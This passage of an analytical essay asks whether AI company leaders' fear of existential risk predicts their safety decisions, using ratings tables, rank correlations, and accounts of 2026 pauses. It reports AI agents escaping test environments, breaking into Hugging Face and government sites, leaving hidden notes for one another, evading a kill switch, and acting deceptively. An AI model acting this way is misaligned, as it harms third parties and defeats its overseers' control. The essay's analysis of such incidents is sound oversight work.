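
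Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's business plan centers on using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Many people who worry about existential risk think self-improving AI is the most likely way for humans to lose control. Anthropic's founders share that worry and are building it anyway, for much the same reason OpenAI's founders gave in 2015. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus also treats slowing down as a matter for the whole industry. Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its premises but would not slow its own progress alone. The following month Amodei announced a delay that did not depend on other companies, so the prospectus did not accurately predict at least one decision.

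### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and did not release it. The company said a year later that it had prioritized using the model for safety research and did not want to speed up progress in AI. It began offering Claude in March 2023, once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

OpenAI had meanwhile launched ChatGPT and become famous. Anthropic might have won some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users if it had launched earlier, so in hindsight it may have given up more by holding back than any other AI company has. The founders could not have known that, because hardly anyone, even at OpenAI, expected a chatbot to become so popular. They did knowingly give up a lead and some early revenue, which was still a sacrifice for a young company that needed money. The trust did not yet exist, and the public record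 does not show whether the board discussed the decision.

### The promise to stop

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first large AI company to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would delay the model or pause training. The policy gave the board and the trust the clearest formal role that either has had in a safety decision. The board approved the policy, and later changes needed the board's approval after consultation with the trust.

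The promise was a costly signal in the CSET report's sense, but Anthropic changed the framework several times over the next two and a half years. The October 2024 version added the clause about less careful rivals. It also let the chief executive and another senior employee decide whether safeguards were adequate, though they had to share their reasoning with the board and the trust before going ahead. Directors and trustees would therefore hear about a dangerous model in advance, unlike Helen Toner, who wasn't told about ChatGPT before its release, but they had no explicit veto.

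The framework first cost Anthropic a noticeable amount in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards before it knew whether the framework required them. These safeguards included tighter security against theft and separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content. An early research version of the screening systems had increased the computing needed to run a model by about 24%. By January 2026, Amodei said the screening systems made up close to 5% of running costs for some models.

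Even 5% is a lot of money at Anthropic's size. Mowshowitz reports third-quarter 2026 revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. If running the models took half of that revenue, and the 5% applied to all of them, the screening would cost about $420 million a quarter, against an operating profit of about $1.8 billion. The real figure is probably lower, since Amodei was describing only some models. A company without concerned leaders might also pay for some screening, because it would not want a terrorist to have used its product.

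Eight days before switching on these safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The rules on amendments imply that the directors approved this change and consulted the trustees. There is no public record of whether any of them asked why the standard had to change just before it applied. Anthropic seems to have adjusted its rules so that it could comply with them, rather than ignored them.

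The largest retreat came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. Under its new policy, it would delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Otherwise, it promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts and to publish regular reports on the risks. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that it made little sense to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

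Kaplan's argument can be correct, but only under certain conditions. Let p be Anthropic's chance of reaching the most powerful AI first and q its lower chance if it pauses. Let a be the risk of catastrophe if Anthropic gets there first, b the risk if a rival does, and d the amount by which the pause reduces a. Pausing alone lowers the total risk only if

q × d > (p − q) × (b − a).

Suppose that a pause would cut Anthropic's chance of winning from 30% to 20%, and that the risk is 10% if Anthropic wins and 20% if a rival does. The pause is then worthwhile only if it reduces Anthropic's own risk by more than five percentage points, to below 5%. If rivals are just as careful as Anthropic, any reduction makes the pause worthwhile. Kaplan's reasoning therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's belief that it is safer than its competitors. Founders who are very worried about AI may be less willing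 to pause if they are also very confident in themselves.

Anthropic's new promise to delay applies only when the company is clearly ahead. Like the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing, it would require nothing in a close race.

The old promise to stop depended on tests that often gave ambiguous results, and it gave Anthropic a reason to decide that it hadn't reached the threshold for stopping. Regular risk reports might reveal more than a threshold that a company never admits to reaching. But people had treated the promise as the main sign that Anthropic's concern would control its behaviour, and the company withdrew it just as its models were becoming dangerous enough for the promise to matter. Any change needed the board's approval, so the directors must have agreed. The trust's appointees on the board at the time were Kreps, Hastings and Liddell, and none of them has publicly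 objected.

When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview six weeks later, it gave its chosen partners up to $100 million in credits to use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. A general release would presumably have earned much more than that, though Anthropic was also short of computing power and could not have served everybody. The limited release also made the model look formidable. No public account describes the trustees or the board taking part in the decision, but executives could have consulted them privately.

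### Does safety sell?

Critics can easily attribute much of this record to commercial interest. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, which want AI that follows instructions, protects confidential information and doesn't embarrass them. A reputation for caution helps to sell it. Daniela Amodei has made a similar point in the company's defence, comparing its published reports on its models' weaknesses to a carmaker's crash tests. If she is right, a chief executive who didn't fear extinction would have made many of the same decisions.

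The explanation works well for testing, safety reports and screening, but less well for Anthropic's decisions to turn customers away. The company said it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That was mainly a decision about which government should have powerful AI, so it shows that the founders will give up revenue for their beliefs, but not specifically for their beliefs about extinction.

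The dispute with the Pentagon was potentially more expensive. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply chain risk. Nolan reports that a federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found that the government had retaliated against it. A divided appeals court upheld the label in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

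The military contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, only slightly more than Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The label could cost far more, because defence contractors and cautious companies may avoid Claude. Anthropic also warns investors that the dispute could seriously damage its reputation however the case ends. But Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store within days of the refusal. The founders could hardly have counted on that when they defied the president, so the refusal is still good evidence that they will take a serious commercial risk on principle.

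The refusal is weaker evidence about existential risk. Someone who dislikes surveillance and has never thought about extinction could have refused the same terms, although Amodei did argue that current AI was too unreliable to control weapons without human supervision. The refusal also came in the same week that Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training. Both decisions fit founders who will accept losses to limit how people use their models, but who are reluctant to stop competing for any reason, including their own fear of AI.

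## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and a comparison of the companies, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust can appoint directors whom investors might not have chosen. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no such body. Stockholders elect the directors of Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta and SpaceX (which bought xAI in February 2026), and at all three a few founders hold a majority of the votes or close to it. Those founders' beliefs should therefore matter more than any other director's, unless executives below them have real freedom to act.

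### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is a division of Google and has no independent board that could overrule its parent. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own super-voting shares that give them about half of Alphabet's votes, usually enough to elect the directors. Page once called Elon Musk a "specieist" for siding with humanity over digital minds. There is no public evidence that any Alphabet director was chosen for being worried about existential risk.

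DeepMind's leaders have continued to voice concern in public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August 2026, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was unclear "how controllable" superintelligence would be. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, also spoke to Fridman and praised self-improving AI as a way to speed up creation.

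The founders' concern is clearest in DeepMind's research, where they had the most say. The institute counted 40 DeepMind papers between 2023 and May 2026 that might help avert extreme risks, compared with 46 from Anthropic and 28 from OpenAI. In 2023 DeepMind published 13, more than the other two combined. It also runs a fund that gives outside safety researchers $5–15 million a year. Both the research and the fund are real safety decisions, but they cost Google very little money.

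DeepMind published a safety framework in 2024 and revised it twice in 2025, adding risks from manipulation and from models that resist human control. The institute's reviewers could not tell which body inside Google could halt a launch without executives' agreement, and they thought later versions had in effect cancelled earlier commitments to pause. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, without a safety report. It called the release experimental and published a short report about three weeks later.

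Google has also opposed most of the state laws that would bind it. The institute records that DeepMind opposed California's 2024 bill SB 1047, and that trade groups linked to Google opposed its milder successor, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A trade group speaks for many companies, so its position is weaker evidence than a company's own letter. Still, the reviewers singled out the gap between Hassabis's public statements and Google's political conduct.

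DeepMind's record in these years resembles its record before 2021. Its leaders' concern about existential risk helps predict what DeepMind studies and writes down, but is much less useful for predicting what Google releases or lobbies for. Google showed less restraint than Hassabis's beliefs alone would have suggested.

### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of Meta's votes, so he could replace any directors who outvoted him. Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist until November 2025, had no such power, but his contempt for the subject of existential risk shaped the company's attitude to it. According to the Future of Life Institute, he thought worrying about superintelligence could wait until someone had at least a rough idea of how to build a machine smarter than a cat. Meta's president of global affairs compared the discussion to a moral panic.

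Meta was freer with its models than its rivals were, as we would expect if a lack of concern predicts a lack of restraint. Until 2025 it let anyone download the weights of its strongest Llama models. A company can't recall weights after releasing them, and users can train the safeguards away. Meta published nine papers on extreme risks while DeepMind published 40. Meta also lobbied against SB 1047, opposed the RAISE Act through three affiliated groups and sought exemptions from the EU's AI Act for open models.

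Meta's financial interests also explain much of this. It made its money from advertising and sold little access to its models, so giving them away lost it few customers and hurt competitors who sold access. Zuckerberg's fear that one untrustworthy company or government might control the strongest AI may also have mattered. Someone who fears that more than humans losing control of AI could give models away out of sincere concern about safety.

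Meta's approach to safety then changed, though Zuckerberg remained in control. In 2025 he hired Alexandr Wang to run the company's AI work. Before joining, Wang had co-written a paper with Eric Schmidt and the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had been considered for OpenAI's board. It described superintelligence as "inescapably a matter of national security". In 2026 Meta released its new flagship model, Muse Spark, without making the weights public, and it gave outside evaluators access beforehand. It also added provisions on loss of control to its safety framework. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the institute's index within half a year.

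This looks like the effect of a more concerned executive under the same owner, but a company that has spent billions on a model also has commercial reasons to stop giving it away, and California's new law took effect in the same months. Wang's writing was largely about hostile states and terrorists, so it is only partial evidence of concern about existential risk.

### Why xAI is the hardest case

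Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. He controlled xAI until SpaceX bought it, and he also holds most of the votes at SpaceX. In the spring of 2026 he told the jury in his case against OpenAI that AI "could kill us all". At DeepMind, concern may have failed to predict safety decisions because the worried people lacked power. That explanation doesn't apply to xAI, because Musk has been both worried and in control throughout.

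xAI's record is nevertheless the worst of the leading American companies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe how xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities and the final version, in August 2025, left them out. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. xAI had promised to share its test results, but the safety report missing from Grok 4's launch appeared only about six weeks later.

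The institute found no papers from xAI on extreme risks, no sign of a meaningful safety team and no public plan for monitoring models used inside the company. Its reviewers also cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children. xAI also moved to a less protective legal form. It had become a benefit corporation in April 2023 but gave up that status in May 2024 without announcing it. In May 2025 it was still claiming the status in court, in the lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission.

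Musk showed concern about AI long before xAI existed. He had warned about it since 2014, paid for much of OpenAI's early work, and gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. The institute's reviewers now give xAI a failing grade, and Musk's fears seem to have little influence on the company's decisions. That record can't be used to show that he isn't concerned, because if leaders with careless records didn't count as concerned, the claim that concern predicts safer decisions could never be proved wrong.

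A better reply is that concern leads to restraint only when combined with certain other beliefs. Musk has argued that an AI that cares about truth and is curious about the universe would want to keep humanity around. Someone who believes this may see building Grok as his main contribution to safety and elaborate testing as a distraction. Musk also started years behind his rivals and thinks AI will probably end up in charge whatever he does. Each of these makes delay seem less useful. But a theory that can predict a leader's decisions only once all these details are known is much weaker than the claim that concerned leaders are more careful.

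Musk supported SB 1047, which would have bound xAI as well as its rivals, while Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. That fits a leader who would accept restraint if his rivals had to accept it too. But the evidence of his support is only one post on his social network, and xAI has taken no public position on SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois bill.

### How the ratings work

Two organisations offer a common measure for comparing the safety decisions of all five companies. For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded each company from F (0) to A+ (4.3) in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

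SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risk, bases its ratings only on companies' safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0% to 100%, and risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance count equally toward the overall score. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion would score only 54%, so the low scores partly reflect a young field and a demanding standard.

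| Company | Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | The same without "information sharing" | SaferAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.40 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 1.98 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.80 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.00 | 21% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.34 | 16% |

SaferAI puts Meta just ahead of DeepMind because Meta's framework described concrete ways a disaster could unfold and committed more firmly to monitoring models after release. DeepMind's framework relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". DeepMind's governance score was 12%, the third-lowest of the twelve. The institute also counts research and test results, in which DeepMind is far ahead.

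xAI's scores from SaferAI are revealing in their detail. It got 22% for identifying risks, the same as DeepMind, and 5% for treating them, the lowest of all. Its framework, like its owner, is better at describing dangers than at committing the company to do something about them.

Both ratings depend heavily on what companies publish, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. SaferAI cannot see whether companies keep the promises it scores, and it assessed Anthropic's framework before the company dropped its general promise to stop training. The institute's evidence is broader but less consistent. For example, its file on OpenAI lists no public position on SB 53, but its summary of the reviewers' comments includes criticism of OpenAI for opposing that law.

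The ratings have also changed quickly. *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024) reported SaferAI's first round, in which xAI got 0 out of 5 and Anthropic led with 2.2. In the institute's index, xAI fell from fourth to seventh between December 2025 and July 2026, although its owner and his views stayed the same. Something other than his concern must have caused the fall, perhaps only the reviewers' reading of new evidence.

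### Concern on both sides of the comparison

These scores partly measure leaders' concern itself. One of the institute's indicators is whether a company's leaders acknowledge catastrophic risks from AI and discuss them publicly, and another is whether the company endorsed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. A correlation between concern and the scores would therefore be partly circular.

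Nobody outside the institute can remove the indicator about leaders' statements from the overall scores, because the experts graded whole domains and chose their own weights. If all ten indicators in the information-sharing domain counted equally, this one would make up a sixtieth of the total. Moving it from F to A+ would then add 0.07 points to a company's score, while the smallest gap between any two of the five companies is 0.27. But a reviewer who cared most about honesty about extreme risks could have given it much more weight.

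The safest fix is to drop the whole domain, as in the table's middle column, which averages the other five published letter grades. The institute appears to round those grades down, so the averages are a little too low. The order of the five companies stays the same.

Some circularity remains, because reviewers who had just read a chief executive's warnings may have judged the company's safety strategy more kindly, or more harshly if they saw hypocrisy. One of the seven reviewers, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk that several of these leaders signed. SaferAI does not score leaders' speeches, so its rating is a useful check.

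### What five companies can prove

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. With n companies, and d the difference between a company's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

which for five companies is simply 1 − Σd²/20.

Judging by what the person running each company's AI work has said over the years, a defensible order from most to least concerned is Amodei, Musk, Hassabis, Altman and Zuckerberg. Altman is below Hassabis because he has softened his warnings. Anthropic ranks first for concern and first in the institute's safety order, and Google DeepMind ranks third in both. xAI is second for concern and fifth for safety, OpenAI is fourth and second, and Meta is fifth and fourth. The squared differences are 0, 0, 9, 4 and 1, for a total of 14, so Spearman's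 ρ is 0.3.

Other ways of ranking the companies by concern are equally defensible. Pichai outranked Hassabis, so perhaps Google's place should depend on Pichai's views. The ranking could also be based on the concern companies express in their official publications, which would put xAI last because it has published almost nothing about extreme risks.

| Whose concern counts | Order, most concerned first | ρ with the institute's order | ρ with SaferAI's order |
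|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the AI work | Anthropic, xAI, DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| The same, but Pichai for Google | Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI, Google, Meta | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The company in its own publications | Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta, xAI | 1.0 | 0.9 |

A researcher could therefore report almost no relationship or a perfect one by changing the definition of concern. The perfect relationship is the least trustworthy, since a company that publishes a lot about safety will score well on ratings that reward publishing. xAI alone accounts for most of the difference between the rows. Without xAI, the first row's correlation with the institute's order would be 0.8, but it would be wrong to exclude a company because it fits the pattern worst.

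Even a very high correlation would prove little, because there are only five companies. They can stand in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders. One of these matches the order of concern exactly (ρ = 1), and four differ from it only by a swap of two neighbours (ρ = 0.9). If concern had nothing to do with safety and every order were equally likely, a correlation of 0.9 or more would therefore occur in 5 cases out of 120. Five other orders are equally extreme in the opposite direction, which gives a two-sided p-value of 10/120, or 0.083. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05, which is possible with five companies only if the two orders match exactly or are exactly reversed (2/120 ≈ 0.017). The correlation of 0.3 in the first row has a p-value of 0.68.

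With only five companies, this test can miss real agreement, as comparing the two ratings shows. They differ only on whether DeepMind or Meta comes third, so the correlation between them is also 0.9. Yet by the usual standard of statistical significance, a researcher could not rule out that the two organisations agree by chance, even though both assessed the safety practices of the same companies.

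The calculation is also too generous because it treats the companies as independent. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, Musk helped found OpenAI before he started xAI, and the three companies hire one another's staff. Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 companies, and there will probably never be that many building the most advanced AI.

The institute's other four companies provide limited further evidence. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, dismisses the pursuit of human-level AI as a "pseudo-religious endeavor", and Mistral came last with a score of 0.33. Z.ai, whose chief executive signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, scored 0.88 and came first among the Chinese companies, but Alibaba's cloud division was only 0.01 behind. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's leaders say so little about extreme risk that any ranking of their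 concern would be a guess.

### Laws that ask the same of everyone

By 2026 governments had begun to require some of the practices that these ratings reward. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models used only inside the company. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident.

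The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and signing the EU's voluntary code of practice is one way to show compliance. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still comply with the act if they sell their models in Europe, so Meta avoided fewer obligations by refusing than it might seem.

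All five companies therefore have to do some of the same things, whatever their leaders believe. If v is the level of safety a company would choose freely and m is the legal minimum, an outsider observes only the larger of the two,

observed level = max(v, m).

Suppose five companies would choose safety levels of 9, 7, 6, 3 and 1. A minimum of 5 changes these to 9, 7, 6, 5 and 5, so the two least careful companies now have the same level. A minimum of 8 leaves the most careful company at 9 and puts the other four at 8. The leaders still disagree as much as before, but their concern now barely predicts what they do.

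xAI's decision to launch Grok 4 without a safety report in 2025 was evidence of its priorities, because the company was free to choose. Failing to publish a report for a similar model in 2026 could break the law, and publishing one on time may show only that the company complies with the law. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies that have published safety frameworks, including all five compared here. Having a framework therefore no longer distinguishes Anthropic from xAI, although the contents of their frameworks still do.

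The laws also make Meta's improvement harder to interpret. SB 53 requires frameworks to address catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's control, and the EU's code also covers loss of control. Meta would have had to write something about loss of control under Wang, LeCun or anyone else. A fairer test of Wang's influence would be whether Meta does more than the legal minimum, such as continuing to withhold the weights of its best models.

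Liability can make a careful company's safety framework look worse. If California can fine a developer for breaking its own rules, the developer's lawyers will advise it to promise less and to write "may" instead of "will", for which SaferAI deducts marks. This may explain some of the recent softening of frameworks, and anyone comparing only the documents would mistake it for a loss of concern.

Anthropic, however, endorsed both SB 53 and the Illinois bill, and gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. If its support helped such laws to pass, its leaders' concern also changed what Meta and xAI do. A comparison between companies would miss that effect. It would even count against the claim that concern predicts safety decisions, because the gap between Anthropic and the others would have narrowed.

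Promises to pause are a better test, because none of these laws requires a company to stop training a model when its rivals continue. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned such promises, so Amodei's company and Zuckerberg's had moved in the same direction. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in 2026 that they would support a pause or slowdown only if their main competitors, including those in China, stopped at the same time under rules that everyone could verify.

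## Incidents, pauses and a new safety-minded director, July to December 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks without waiting for competitors to do the same. Paul Christiano, who has warned about existential risk more openly than any other OpenAI director since 2023, joined the nonprofit's board 22 days later. His appointment cannot explain the first pause, but it might explain some of what OpenAI did afterwards.

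### The break-in at Hugging Face and the first pause

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Some of the AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the agents began trying to escape on 9 July and reached Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI apparently did not realise until the FBI called on 18 or 19 July. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services. For months the agents had left one another notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about.

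Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own investigation found that agents in one training run had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings, and that the training may have reinforced this behaviour. IT Brief New Zealand describes another case, in which OpenAI withdrew a model from internal use because it kept looking for ways around its restrictions. The company brought it back with better monitoring and tighter limits. Withdrawing the model was a real safety decision, but it required little sacrifice because OpenAI had only just begun a limited internal trial.

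After the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had "critical" hacking abilities. It slowed Astra's development and told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

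OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the two-week pause. The company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to maximize reward, only for the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold with no restart date. Smaller training runs and product work continued.

OpenAI gave the break-in and Astra as its two reasons, but it also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The 2025 version of its safety framework already required a halt at the "critical" level, and few of OpenAI's directors were known for worrying about extinction when the company adopted it. The written rule may have led to a halt that a worried board would otherwise have had to demand. It still left some room for judgment, since executives in more of a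 hurry could have called the evidence about Astra inconclusive and kept training while they ran more tests.

The time OpenAI lost to the pause probably mattered more than the money it spent. The company estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Experts told Forlini that the computing for the investigation cost $4–15 million, which is very little for a company reportedly preparing a trillion-dollar share sale.

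OpenAI's statement did not mention the Safety and Security Committee, and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the pause to reporters. The committee may still have pressed for the pause without the public knowing. The public learned of the committee's two earlier delays only because its chair, Zico Kolter, had to testify in court.

### Why Christiano joined

Christiano thinks AI companies may soon automate their own research. OpenAI had predicted it might be able to do this fully within 18 months, and his own guess ranged from several months to several years. Automated researchers could improve the methods used to train their successors, which would then do better research. Christiano wrote that if computing power did not limit this process too much, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language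 models.

Companies train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. Researchers had long treated this as a theoretical possibility, but the summer's incidents convinced Christiano that it was more than theoretical. He expects humanity to lose control permanently if companies build superintelligence without much better alignment, and he thinks most people could die.

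He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its practices. He thought an acceptable level of risk would require international coordination, but that a single company could still do a lot, including slowing down.

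According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano sits on the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee, but is a non-voting observer on the for-profit company's board. He has a say in who the company's directors are, because the nonprofit appoints them. If the committee's other members are still the four who served from September 2024, he has one of its five votes.

This arrangement also helped OpenAI keep its promise to California's attorney general to add another director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. A director with a vote on the company's board would not have counted. By September the deadline was only weeks away, so OpenAI would have had to appoint someone soon even without the incident involving its agents and Hugging Face.

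The Foundation did not have to choose someone who thinks the industry is heading for disaster. It said its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and it may have meant this. OpenAI also badly needed credibility on safety that month, and it could gain some by giving a respected critic one vote, while giving up little control. The events that made OpenAI cautious probably also made Christiano more attractive as a director, so they could explain a correlation between his presence on the board and later restraint.

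Christiano asked the world to judge AI companies "by externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, withholding a model from sale is better evidence of restraint than pausing a training run. Anyone can see whether a company has launched a product, but outsiders cannot check whether it has paused training unless the company gives them access.

### What followed his appointment

A week after Christiano joined, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a process for staff to report such problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). On 25 September it said it was reviewing several occasions that summer when its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. For example, agents had used developer keys to reach data at the Department of Education, but obtained only public information. Hours later OpenAI paused training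 of its latest models for the second time. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

Reports differ on what prompted this pause. Condon links it to the incidents involving government websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links it to a separate incident on 20 September, when a research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in its internet filtering and the kill switch failed. TechSpot's account is more convincing, because the website incidents were months old and an escape during training is an obvious reason to stop training.

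Three days later OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model persisted longer with its tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. It was also more prone to deception than earlier models, according to Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026).

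| Announced in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Stated reason | Scope or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Slowed Astra's development | Could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities | Possible delay to the release |
| 18 August | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | The break-in and the findings about Astra | Largest run still on hold; about 20% more computing for monitored models |
| 25 September | Paused training of its latest models | Needed more safeguards | No restart date |
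| 28 September | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests | A lost launch, the day before its developer conference |

Shelving the model was OpenAI's clearest act of costly restraint that year. Customers threatened to switch to Anthropic, and OpenAI had to explain itself to developers the next morning. But the loss was temporary, because the company kept the underlying model as a base for later versions and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

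OpenAI also kept selling models it had already trained. *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026), from the small French site Le Recul, reports that four days after the second pause OpenAI released another model it rated "critical" for cybersecurity. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, the version already on the market, made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

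Christiano's influence is hard to see in this record. OpenAI announced two major acts of restraint in the 50 days between disclosing the break-in and appointing him, and two more in the 82 days from then to the end of November, so the rate fell, if anything. The later decisions were probably bigger sacrifices, but OpenAI said its researchers had raised the concerns about GPT-6.1, and a director who had joined less than three weeks earlier would have had little time to change how the company tests models.

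Sam Altman had also announced the new approach before Christiano arrived. He told Axios, in *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, that he suspected progress on alignment and safety would set the company's pace from then on. In November, Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were much better, but OpenAI released a new model that month (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). Christiano was speaking for himself, and he may have more influence in meetings that outsiders cannot observe. But nobody has yet identified a decision that OpenAI would have made differently without him.

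### Anthropic's pauses

At the start of September, Anthropic revealed that it too had stopped some training, for several weeks, on models it had not yet released. The pause came after two incidents that became public in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), the model kept treating its environment as a simulation even after encountering evidence that it was on the live internet. Anthropic built a system to block attempts to escape from tests, cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters, and said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

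Two weeks before this announcement, Anthropic had said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If Anthropic's own pause lasted several weeks and was over by the end of August, the company was probably in the middle of it when it said this.

Dario Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown, for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that a more capable group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12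 months. He wanted every leading company to act as if the attack had been its own, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees.

On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic will not use any new frontier model for research on making AI more capable during the first 14 days after training it.

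In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. The delay is therefore the best example in these months of a concerned leader holding back without an immediate emergency. Incidents still played an indirect part. By his own account, the attack on Hugging Face had helped to change his mind, increasing the concern that led to the delay.

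### How much time the delay buys

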